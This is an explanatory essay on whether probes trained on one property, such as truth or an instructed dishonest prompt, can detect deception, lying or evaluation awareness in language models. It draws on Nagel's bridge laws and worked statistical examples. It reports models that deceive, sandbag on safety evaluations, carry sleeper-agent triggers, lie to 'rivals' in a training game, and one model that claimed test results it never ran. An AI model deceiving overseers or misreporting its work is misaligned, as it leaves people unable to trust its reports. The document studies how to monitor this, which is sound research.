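# When a Probe for One Property Can Stand In for Another Safety Property

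## What probes are and which safety properties they are meant to detect

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and returns a score for some property, such as whether a sentence is true or whether the model is deceiving its user. Researchers use probes for safety because a model's output can be a poor guide to such properties. For example, a well-made lie reads just like an honest answer. Researchers often train a probe on one property and then use it to detect another. They may use a probe trained on the truth of statements as a lie detector, or one trained on contradictions between a prompt and the model's training as a hallucination detector. Whether this is sound depends on how the two properties are related, so it helps to be exact about what a probe computes and what words like "lie" and "hallucination"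 cover.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of several thousand numbers, which each of its layers updates in turn. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has 80 layers. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation.

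A layer does not replace the list that reaches it but adds to it. For a single token, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the step as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the activation after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of a small neural network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because of attention, the activation at one token can carry traces of anything earlier in the text, including an instruction several sentences back.

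A linear probe scores an activation h with a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results. If an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (1, 0.5, −2) with b = 0.3, the score would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The weight vector, seen as a line through the space of possible activations, is the probe's direction, and the score measures how far along that line an activation lies. (Whether the model itself makes any use of the direction is a separate matter.)

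The weights come from labelled examples. A researcher collects activations, marks each one y = 1 if the property is present and y = 0 if it is absent, and usually fits the weights by logistic regression. This method converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and then adjusts w and b to make the average of

−[y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))]

as small as possible. The quantity is small when positive examples score well above zero and negative ones well below. Nothing in the procedure refers to what the label means. Any feature of the activations that separates the two groups will bring the loss down, whether or not it is the feature the researcher had in mind.

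A response has many tokens and so many activations. The simplest solution is to score every token and take the mean. The user of the probe then picks a threshold and flags any response whose mean is above it. This takes very little extra compute. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the compute required.

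### AUROC

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a deception probe scores five responses as follows.

| Rank | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | deceptive |
| 2 | 1.4 | deceptive |
| 3 | 0.9 | honest |
| 4 | 0.3 | deceptive |
| 5 | −0.5 | honest |

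Three deceptive and two honest responses make six deceptive-honest pairs. The probe orders five of them correctly and misorders the sixth, where the deceptive response scores 0.3 and the honest one 0.9. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that honest responses tend to score higher than deceptive ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold, so it can make a probe look better than it is. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports a case from Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies produced by four open models. In one of its datasets, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. A probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct usually scored these lies higher than honest replies. But at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to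 ordinary instructions, it caught none of the lies.

### Building a deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research introduced the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the probe is built and uses it as a baseline.

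The training data is built from a list of simple factual sentences, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." Each sentence appears twice, once after a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that tells the model to act as an honest person making statements about the world, and once after a system prompt that asks for a dishonest person. The researchers insert the sentence as though the model had written it in reply, run the model over the whole text, and record the activations at one chosen layer for each token of the reply.

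They then discard the last five tokens. This cuts the whale sentence to roughly "The blue whale is the", which ends before the word "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has little chance to learn whether the statement is true. They fit a logistic regression to the remaining activations, with the dishonest prompt as the positive label. Since the remaining words are the same under both prompts, any difference between the two groups of activations must come from the system prompt through attention.

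Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such a probe detects the intent to deceive, but the training labels record only which instruction came before each sentence. The training set contains no lies that the model produced itself.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings very different from a list of facts, and it worked surprisingly well. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on inside information and conceals this from a manager. In another, it sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The reported AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, though results were much worse in later tests on other kinds of deception. Such figures should be read with the comparison in mind, because distinguishing a deceptive response from an unrelated chat is a different task from distinguishing it from an honest response in the same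 scenario. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression was the best probe type in the original study for distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text, while the types performed about equally at distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones.

Besides deception, researchers have trained linear probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice, and evaluation awareness, an internal sign that the model is treating its situation as a test. Probes suit evaluation awareness because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, asking a model whether it is being tested may itself reveal the test.

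Google DeepMind also uses probes outside research, in public versions of its Gemini model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In tests before deployment, Kramár and colleagues got the best results when a probe decided the clear cases and a language model decided the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

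### Lies, hallucinations and misleading truths

A request for cyberattack code is fairly easy to define. The properties on the honesty side are harder, because the same words can be a lie in one setting and an innocent error in another. Take the false sentence "Antibiotics cure the common cold." (Colds come from viruses, which antibiotics do not affect.)

| How the sentence comes about | Does the model represent it as false? | What it is |
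|---|---|---|
| Training taught the model a popular misconception, and it repeats it | No | An honest mistake |
| The model answers correctly when asked neutrally, but says this to a customer while acting as a pharmacy's sales agent | Yes | A lie |
| A user asks for a comic sketch about a quack doctor, and the doctor speaks the line | Yes | Role-play |
| The prompt includes a leaflet with this claim, and the model repeats it in answer to a question | Perhaps | Repetition of a wrong document |

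All four are falsehoods, because a falsehood is any statement that doesn't match the world. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but asserts as true. Applying this definition to a language model requires some account of what the model "believes". Al Zami and colleagues follow Liars' Bench in taking a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. By that test, the sales agent is lying, but the model with the misconception is not.

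The honest mistake is a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported output presented as fact, with no intent to deceive required. The leaflet may involve a knowledge conflict, a contradiction between what the prompt says and what the model learned in training. Any such conflict exists as soon as the leaflet is in the prompt, and it remains even if the model corrects the leaflet in its answer.

A model can also produce the same sentence through sycophantic lying. In this case, a user says that antibiotics will surely clear up a cold, and the model agrees instead of giving the answer it would otherwise have given.

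Deception is broader than lying and includes any way of causing or trying to cause a false belief, such as omission or misleading truths. The pharmacy's sales agent could instead say, "Most people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within ten days." This is true because most people with a cold recover that quickly whatever they take, but the customer will probably still buy the antibiotics.

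*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions differently. It defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, with or without intent. Its taxonomy classifies cases by what the output misrepresents, by the mechanism (fabrication, omission or "pragmatic distortion", which means misleading with true statements), and by how far the output serves a goal. Hallucination and most sycophancy fall at the low end of the goal scale, under "behavioral deception", where false output is a side effect of training. Strategic deception, at the high end, requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason.

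One example is a model that overstates the clinical evidence for an anxiety supplement. It might lack good information, it might have learned that agreeing with users earns approval, or it might be trying to keep the user engaged. The text is identical in all three cases, and all three would count as deception.

Huan and colleagues take the opposite view and treat hallucination as distinct from deception and lying because it is unintentional. They define deception as an intentional act and lying as knowingly producing falsehoods to serve a further aim. They measure the hallucination rate as the chance of a wrong answer to a plain question, and the lying rate as the chance of a wrong answer to a question the model can answer when it has an instruction or an incentive to mislead. They also describe hallucination as output unfaithful to the source provided. By that description, the model that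 faithfully repeats a wrong leaflet has not hallucinated, though it has under the broader definition.

Opinions also differ on whether false statements made in role-play are lies. When a model plays a quack doctor, its false claims are not lies in the ordinary sense, because nobody offers them to the user as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) still counts such claims as lies if they contradict what the model says in its default role as an assistant, because a user who reads a role-played conspiracy theorist's claims sees the same false content whatever produced it.

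Whether a probe works as a deception detector depends on these differences in definition. A probe that catches hallucinations detects one kind of deception if hallucination counts as deception, but it may detect none if deception requires intent.

There is also some evidence that the distinction between error and lie corresponds to something inside models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a coding session in which the model reported that one game strategy had won decisively in its test runs, although it had no way to run anything. Anthropic had applied a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions (a different technique from a linear probe), and the descriptions at those tokens were of an invented experiment. If these descriptions are accurate, the claim was closer to a lie, though the text alone looks like an ordinary hallucination. The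 card also reports separate measurements of the two failings. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor on factual questions, but it was more likely to contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure.

### Why one probe stands in for another

The main reason is the effort needed to label examples, which is small for truth. Von Klinski and colleagues describe a standard truth probe trained on statements about which country a city is in and what Spanish words mean in English. Anyone with an atlas and a dictionary can mark these statements true or false, and a short script can generate as many as needed.

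Some training sets are even smaller. In 2024 Anthropic built probes to predict when a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden cue, was about to do so. Anthropic trained them on small generic datasets that contained no information specific to the sleeper agents. In the version that von Klinski and colleagues retested, the entire training set is the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with yes and once with no.

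Labeling lies takes far more work, because the researcher has to find out what the model represents as true before calling any statement a lie. For each question in their role-play dataset, von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers from the model in its default role and threw out questions where those answers did not match the facts. They also needed false answers that the model had generated itself, and the first author checked the retained responses by hand. Strategic deception is even harder to label, since the label depends on why the model produced the output, and the transcript may not show this. The instruction pairs of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this work because the researcher writes the dishonest prompt, which determines the label. The hope is that being told to deceive produces the same pattern in the model's activations as deceiving for its own reasons.

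A probe's name often doesn't show that it was trained on a different property. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight published probes and noted that several presented as deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies. Such a probe may do very well at flagging the sales agent's false claim about antibiotics but miss the misleading true sentence about feeling better within ten days. Published test scores would seldom reveal this gap, because all 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test fabrication, while only three address misleading truths.

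## Bridge laws: what must connect two properties before one can replace the other

Scientists often detect one property by measuring another. For example, they read temperature from the expansion of mercury in a thermometer. This works only if something connects the two properties. Philosophers of science who study reduction, the explanation of one scientific theory by another, call statements of such connections bridge laws. By analogy, a bridge claim links the property a probe learned to detect (the probed property) to the safety property its user wants to know about (the property of interest).

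### Nagel's model of reduction

The standard account of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961). His main example is the gas law

pV = kT

where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature, and k a constant for a given mass of gas. The law began as a summary of experiments. In the nineteenth century, physicists derived it from mechanics by treating a gas as a very large number of tiny elastic balls.

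The balls obey Newton's laws and constantly strike the walls of the container, and these impacts produce the pressure. With a statistical assumption about the balls' positions and velocities, it follows that

pV = 2E/3

where E is the kinetic energy of the molecules, which for a fixed quantity of gas is proportional to the average energy per molecule. This resembles the gas law but contains no T. Algebra cannot supply it, because the word "temperature" does not occur in the theory of moving balls. The derivation needs an additional postulate,

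2E/3 = kT

which makes temperature proportional to the molecules' mean kinetic energy. Substituting it gives pV = kT.

Nagel drew two general conditions from cases like this. Connectability requires assumptions that link each term found only in the theory to be explained, such as "temperature", to terms of the explaining theory. Derivability requires that the laws of the theory to be explained follow logically from the explaining theory and these assumptions. A connection does not always make the derivation possible, but one of the form "A if and only if B" does, because B can then replace A in every law.

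He also wanted the premises to have independent support, since anyone can derive a law from premises chosen for that purpose. He thought physicists would see the temperature postulate as ad hoc if the gas law were the only result. The reduction was impressive because it connected many laws of heat that had seemed unrelated. By the same reasoning, a bridge claim for a probe is weak if its only support is the benchmark that suggested it.

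### Meaning, convention or fact

According to Nagel, a bridge law might follow from the meanings of its terms, be a convention that scientists adopt, or be a factual hypothesis about the world.

Nagel ruled out a link by meaning in the case of temperature, because someone who says a glass of milk is at 10 °C is not talking about molecules and may never have heard of them. He concluded that whether the postulate is a convention or a factual claim depends on how physicists set out the theory. If they can find the molecules' energy only by taking the temperature, the postulate is a convention and no experiment can test it. But if they can also calculate the energy from other measurements, for example by linking the theory to a gas's viscosity, they can check whether it is proportional to temperature. The postulate is then a hypothesis that could turn out false.

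A bridge claim for a probe can be a definition, a convention, or a factual claim. "Every lie is a case of deception" is true by definition if deception includes lying. A developer who labels a truth probe's output "deception score" is adopting a convention, and users can't tell from the label how often the flagged answers are deceptive. "When this model gives a false answer, it is usually trying to mislead" is a factual claim and needs evidence.

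For factual links, Nagel required that each side could in principle be established independently of the other. A researcher who wants to show that false answers are deceptive therefore needs a way to recognise deception that doesn't rely on falsehood. If the researcher labels every false answer as deceptive, a truth probe will match the labels very well, but only because of how the researcher chose them.

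Nagel also considered the objection that no bridge law is necessary because physicists now define temperature as mean kinetic energy. He replied that the gas law was about temperature in the older sense, which thermometers measure. With the new definition, one can derive a sentence that looks the same but means something else, and getting back to the original law requires the hypothesis that the definition was supposed to replace. Similarly, redefining deception as false output would make the truth probe a deception detector by definition, but anyone worried about deliberate misleading would still need to know how often it coincides with false output.

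### Identity or lawful correlation

Philosophers disagree about how strong a factual link has to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Reduction* (van Riel and Van Gulick, revised April 2025), some think that bridge laws state identities, so that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Others require only that the two properties occur together as a matter of natural law. The entry lists *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) under this weaker view.

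Both sides can appeal to Nagel. His formal conditions require only connection and derivation, but he also wrote that reduction seems to show that apparently different traits are "really identical". *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model* (2011) argues that his official model is incompatible with his more careful remarks.

One reason to require identity is that, as Fodor (1974) pointed out in *Special Sciences*, if bridge laws stated only correlations between mental and physical properties, someone who believed that mental events are not physical could accept all of them. Another is that a correlation still has to be explained, whereas an identity does not. In practice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is often hard to tell whether one has found a correlation or an identity. Clarke argues in *The Correlation Argument for Reductionism* that the difference may be smaller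 than it seems, because if a property's causal powers make it the property it is, then two properties that necessarily occur together are the same property.

An accidental match is a weaker link than either of these. Fodor's example is money. People have paid each other with strings of shells, dollar bills and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. An immortal physicist could wait until the end of history and then find some physical description that fits every payment ever made. But we couldn't rely on that description for forms of payment that people could have used and never did. The match would therefore not be a law, because a law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones.

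Identity would be the ideal basis for a substitute probe, because no new setting could separate two identical properties. Falsehood and deception are not identical, since people and models can mislead with true statements. The answer is less clear for some other pairs. For example, a model told to deceive may or may not be in the same internal state as a model deceiving for its own reasons.

However, a probe for one property can detect another even if the two aren't identical. The properties only need to go together in new cases, and a lawful correlation is enough for this. An accidental correlation can look exactly the same in the test data but may not hold in new cases.

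### One-way bridge laws

Bridge laws usually take the form "A if and only if B", which means that A implies B and B implies A. Whether reduction needs both implications became important because of multiple realizability, the thesis that different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level property. If pain is multiply realizable, for example, a certain brain state may be sufficient for pain without being necessary.

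Richardson (1979), in *Functionalism and Reductionism*, argued that this is no obstacle to reduction as Nagel understood it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he held that derivability requires only one-way conditionals, which give sufficient conditions at the lower level. Nagel offers some support for this, since he allows a factual bridge law to state either a sufficient condition or a necessary and sufficient one. But he also warned in a footnote that a one-way law "If B, then A" does not in general guarantee the derivation.

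Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, divide the question. They think that one-way conditionals are sufficient for explaining single cases but not for deriving the laws of the higher-level theory. An invented example from genetics shows why. Suppose that all pea plants with gene G have purple flowers, and that biologists want to derive this from a molecular law that all plants with DNA sequence d produce a certain pigment. The derivation has three steps:

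1. This plant has gene G, so it has sequence d.
2. It has sequence d, so it produces the pigment.
3. It produces the pigment, so its flowers are purple.

The first step goes from the higher level to the lower, and the third goes back up. If biologists know only that d is sufficient for G, they can explain why a particular plant with d has the gene, but they cannot take the first step, because a plant might have G through some other sequence. Adding the other sequences one at a time would help only if the list were complete, and the claim that every plant with G has one of the listed sequences is a conditional in the other direction, from G to the sequences.

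The direction of a one-way bridge claim determines which kind of error it rules out. Suppose a probe detects its own property perfectly. If that property implies the property of interest, every case the probe flags has the property of interest, so precision (the share of flagged cases that have it) is 100%. If the property of interest implies the probed property instead, the probe flags every case that has the property of interest, so recall (the share of those cases that the probe flags) is 100%.

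| Bridge claim | What it secures | A case that would refute it, for falsehood and deception |
|---|---|---|
| If the probed property is present, so is the property of interest | Perfect precision | An honest mistake |
| If the property of interest is present, so is the probed property | Perfect recall | A misleading truth |

Someone who acts on the probe's alarms, for example by blocking an answer, mainly needs the claim that secures precision, while someone who treats a low score as evidence that nothing is wrong needs the claim that secures recall. Only someone who does both needs a two-way bridge claim.

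### The three links in a substitution

The analogy with reduction is imperfect. Nagel's bridge laws connect two theories so that the laws of one can be explained by deriving them from the other. Someone who uses a truth probe to look for deception has no laws of deception to derive, and need not think that truth is more fundamental than deception. Both properties belong to the same system, and in practice they are linked by a measurement that may be wrong. Nagel's derivations also need premises that hold without exception, which most bridge claims for probes do not.

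The substitution therefore depends on three links:

1. **Measurement.** The score tracks the probed property.
2. **Bridge.** The probed property goes with the property of interest.
3. **Scope.** Both of these hold where the user applies the probe.

Nagel's discussion of thermometers also illustrates scope. Mercury vaporises a little above 350 °C, so a mercury thermometer is no use for a substance that melts at 15,000 degrees. Physicists can still speak of such temperatures because temperature has other effects, such as changes in electrical resistance, and known laws relate these effects to one another. Most probes have no comparable laws. For example, researchers have no established law for predicting how far a probe trained on short factual sentences will continue to work in long conversations.

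The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues involves all three links. Its labels record only whether a dishonest instruction is present, so that is, strictly speaking, the property it probes. The measurement link holds if the probe's score reflects that instruction. The bridge holds if the state the instruction produces also accompanies deception. The scope must extend to a simulated stock trader that nobody has told to lie. A high AUROC in the trading scenario is evidence that all three links hold, while a low one would show that at least one had failed without identifying which.

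### A perfect falsehood probe as a deception detector

An invented example shows how much error the bridge law alone can introduce. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. 100 are false, of which 20 are lies and 80 are honest mistakes. The other 900 are true, but 10 of them are deceptive because they leave out something important.

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 20 | 80 | 100 |
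| True | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A perfect falsehood probe flags all 100 false answers and nothing else. As a deception detector, it has a precision of 20%, because 80 of those answers are honest mistakes. Its recall is about 67%, because it catches 20 of the 30 deceptive answers and misses the 10 that are misleading but true.

To find the AUROC, we compare each of the 30 deceptive answers with each of the 970 others. The probe gives all false answers the same high score and all true answers the same low score. A tie counts as half because ordering the two answers at random would be right half the time.

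| Deceptive answer | Other answer | Pairs | Credit for correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Honest true answer | 17,800 | 17,800 |
| Lie | Honest mistake | 1,600 | 800 |
| Misleading truth | Honest true answer | 8,900 | 4,450 |
| Misleading truth | Honest mistake | 800 | 0 |
| Total | | 29,100 | 23,050 |

The AUROC is 23,050/29,100, or about 0.79, which is well above guessing. More training on true and false statements cannot make the probe a better deception detector, because it already detects falsehood perfectly, but a researcher who saw only the AUROC might conclude that the probe was fairly good and needed more training. Accuracy is also misleading. The probe classifies 910 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while a rule that never flags anything would get 970 right.

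The results also depend heavily on how many honest mistakes the model makes. In the table below, the model tells the same 20 lies and 10 misleading truths each time, and only the difficulty of the questions changes.

| Honest mistakes per 1,000 answers | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% | 0.83 |
| 80 | 20% | 67% | 0.79 |
| 380 | 5% | 67% | 0.64 |

This affects how to read published results, because researchers who build datasets of lies often remove the questions that the model cannot answer, as von Klinski and colleagues did for their role-play dataset. Their test conditions are then close to the top row of the table, while a user whose model faces harder questions may be in the bottom row, even if the probe and the model's tendency to deceive are the same.

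Real probes also make mistakes about their own property, and a one-way bridge claim does not limit all of these mistakes equally. If every case of the probed property is also a case of the property of interest, the probe's precision for the property of interest is at least as high as for the probed property, because every correct alarm remains correct.

Recall has no such protection, even when the bridge claim from lying to falsehood has no exceptions, as in the example, where every lie is a false answer. If the probe catches only 90 of the 100 false answers, the 10 it misses could all be lies. It would then catch 10 of the 20 lies, so its recall would be 90% for falsehoods but only 50% for lies. With only 10 lies, it could miss all of them. High overall recall is therefore weak evidence of high recall on a rare subgroup, and lies may well be a rare subgroup of false answers.

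### Why chained correlations guarantee little

Exact bridge laws can be chained. Fodor noted that psychology might reduce to physics by way of neurology and biochemistry, and that the intermediate steps make no difference to the logic. If A always occurs with B, and B always occurs with C, then A always occurs with C. This reasoning does not carry over to correlations. If a probe's score correlates well with falsehood, and falsehood correlates well with deception, the score need not correlate reasonably well with deception.

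Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Let r₁ be the correlation between the score and the probed property, and r₂ the correlation between the probed property and the property of interest. A straight-line prediction from the probed property accounts for part of the variation in the score and part of the variation in the property of interest, and in each case something is left over. The correlation between the score and the property of interest is then

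r = r₁r₂ + c√((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where c is the correlation between the two leftover parts. If these are unrelated, c is 0 and r is just the product r₁r₂. But c can be as low as −1, so the most that the two correlations guarantee is

r ≥ r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.7, their product is 0.56, but the third correlation can be as low as 0.56 − √(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.13. Its maximum, when c = 1, is about 0.99. So even when the first two correlations are fairly high, the third can take almost any positive value.

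The minimum is a real possibility and not just a limit on paper. Consider 200 answers, half of them false, with the following scores.

| Type of answer | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False, not deceptive | 15 | 2.23 |
| False, deceptive | 85 | 0.55 |
| True, not deceptive | 85 | −0.55 |
| True, deceptive | 15 | −2.23 |

Falsehood and deception correlate at 0.7 here. The probe ranks every false answer above every true one, and its score correlates at 0.8 with falsehood, short of 1 because scores vary within each group. Yet the score correlates at only 0.13 with deception, because deceptive answers score lower than other false answers. The AUROC for deception is higher, about 0.72, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. But a cautious user who set the threshold at 1 would get 15 alarms, all for honest mistakes.

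A milder version of this contrived pattern is easy to imagine. For example, a probe might respond partly to signs of uncertainty, which could be stronger when a model is guessing than when it is lying about something it knows.

When two of the correlations are positive, the formula guarantees that the third is positive only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. Two correlations of 0.7 narrowly miss this threshold, while two of 0.9 guarantee a third of at least 0.62. In the 1,000-answer example, the correlation between falsehood and deception is about 0.33, so a probe's score would need a correlation of more than 0.94 with falsehood to guarantee a positive correlation with deception.

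Even these guarantees assume that both correlations come from the same set of answers. If a researcher measures the first on statements about cities and the second on conversations with customers, the formula guarantees nothing about either setting. The researcher could instead directly measure how well the score tracks deception in the setting where the probe will be used. But that requires answers labelled as deceptive or not, which the researcher hoped to avoid needing by training the probe on truth.

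## When training labels cannot tell two properties apart

The measurement link, from a probe's score to its probed property, can fail even if the probe makes no mistakes on its training data. Suppose someone trains a truth probe on sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Each sentence is true exactly when it pairs a city with its country, so the probe could learn either property. The two properties differ on a sentence like "Paris is not in France", which pairs Paris with its country but is false. This is an example of aliasing, in which two properties have identical labels on all the training data, so training cannot distinguish them. Testing on more sentences of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the two properties have the same labels there too.

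### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied aliasing with a game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It replies with one of two letters, and the letter that stands for 1 changes from trial to trial.

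Every trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, the answer the rules of the game require. The two are equal on ally trials and opposite on rival trials. A researcher who has only honest conversations would train a truth probe on the ally trials, using the true bit as the label. A researcher who wanted to detect the prescribed answer would train on the same activations and labels, and would get a probe with the same weights.

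On rival trials, it matters which of the two names is right. Suppose the probe scores four of them as follows.

| Rival trial | Score | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −1.2 | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC for truth compares each trial whose true bit is 1 (B and D) with each trial whose true bit is 0 (A and C). Only one of these four pairs, B and C, is in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.25. The AUROC for the prescribed answer uses the same four pairs, but A and C should score higher, so three pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

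The two figures add up to 1 however many trials there are. Let N be the number of pairs, W the number in which the trial with true bit 1 scores higher, L the number in which it scores lower, and T the number of ties. Then

AUROC for truth = (W + T/2)/N

AUROC for the prescribed answer = (L + T/2)/N

and the sum is (W + L + T)/N = 1, because every pair is a W, an L or a T. A very low AUROC for truth and a very high one for the prescribed answer are therefore the same finding.

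### Training on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by rewarding it for playing the game well. After training, it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the model's final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three separate training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the ally-trained probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

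The ally-trained probe also ranked the true bit correctly at earlier layers. In one run, its AUROC had dropped to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 by layer 27. A natural explanation is that the late layers mostly carry the answer the model is about to give. But the experiment cannot separate that answer from the one the rules prescribed, because this model almost never broke the rules.

Aliasing does not always make a probe reverse. A Llama model and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes still ranked the truth correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The same Llama model, trained with different settings, lied to rivals every time, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.056. The training labels were aliased in all three cases, so a researcher could not have used them to predict which result to expect.

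Adding trials on which the two labels disagree is an old way to separate two properties. Jayabahu compares it to 2024 work by Bürger and colleagues, who found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative sentences also reflects whether a sentence contains a negation. They found that adding negated sentences separates truth from negation.

The mixed training set was also about twice as large (700 trials against roughly 350), and Jayabahu did not compare sets of equal size, so the difference between 0.006 and 1.000 does not isolate the effect of mixing. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if a model's deception has gone unnoticed.

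A limitation that Jayabahu considers more important is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy that the model has carried forward. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work the bit out. For example, the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q, and the prompt gives 74 items for P and 21 for Q. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-trained probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This makes simple copying less likely, at least in that version. However, none of the models deceived reliably in the harder game, and three attempts to train one to do so with rewards failed.

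Even a perfect AUROC shows only that some weighted sum of the activations recovers the binary label. The model may not represent that information as a belief or use it to produce its answer.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often want to know whether a model's internal state changes between conditions, such as two prompts or two stages of training. They can train a new probe in each condition, or train one probe and keep it frozen across all of them. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Jayabahu trained the frozen probe on ally trials under one reference wording.

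| Probe | Range of AUROCs for truth on rival trials, over the other 14 wordings | AUROC on the wording with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted for each wording | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.080 |
| Frozen | 0.875 to 1.000 | 0.986 |

On the wording with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly but disagreed almost completely about the same rival trials. Their accuracy on honest examples therefore did not predict the disagreement. The model's behaviour did not explain the refitted scores either. It lied to rivals about 80% of the time under each of two wordings, but the refitted AUROCs were 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

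When a refitted probe's score changes, either the activations or the probe may have changed. Freezing the probe rules out a change in the probe, but a frozen probe can be wrong in a new setting. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-trained probe from the game with a stated bit to the game with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model. A refitted probe reached 1.000. Reporting both scores at least shows whether a conclusion depends on freezing or refitting the probe.

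### How a direction depends on its prompt

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested the effect of wording more systematically, for evaluation awareness rather than truth. A common way to find a direction for evaluation awareness is to average a model's activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and put them around identical tasks. Pairing each test version with each ordinary version gave 36 directions for each model.

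Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who checked a direction only by collecting more tasks would find it extremely stable and miss that another pair of wordings gives a different direction.

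The wording even determined whether evaluation awareness seemed to rise or fall with model size. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between size and score was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. This range includes the results of two earlier studies that reported opposite trends. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Four models are too few to estimate that figure precisely. The exact numbers varied in two other model families, but differences between models accounted for little of the variance there too.

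Prompt wording matters just as much for deception probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes, varying the honest and dishonest prompts, factual sentences, layers and tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma-2-9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B, while the factual sentences explained 2.5% and 4.5%. They see this as evidence that the probes detect intent, but the same result would appear if each probe had learned the peculiarities of its own pair of prompts.

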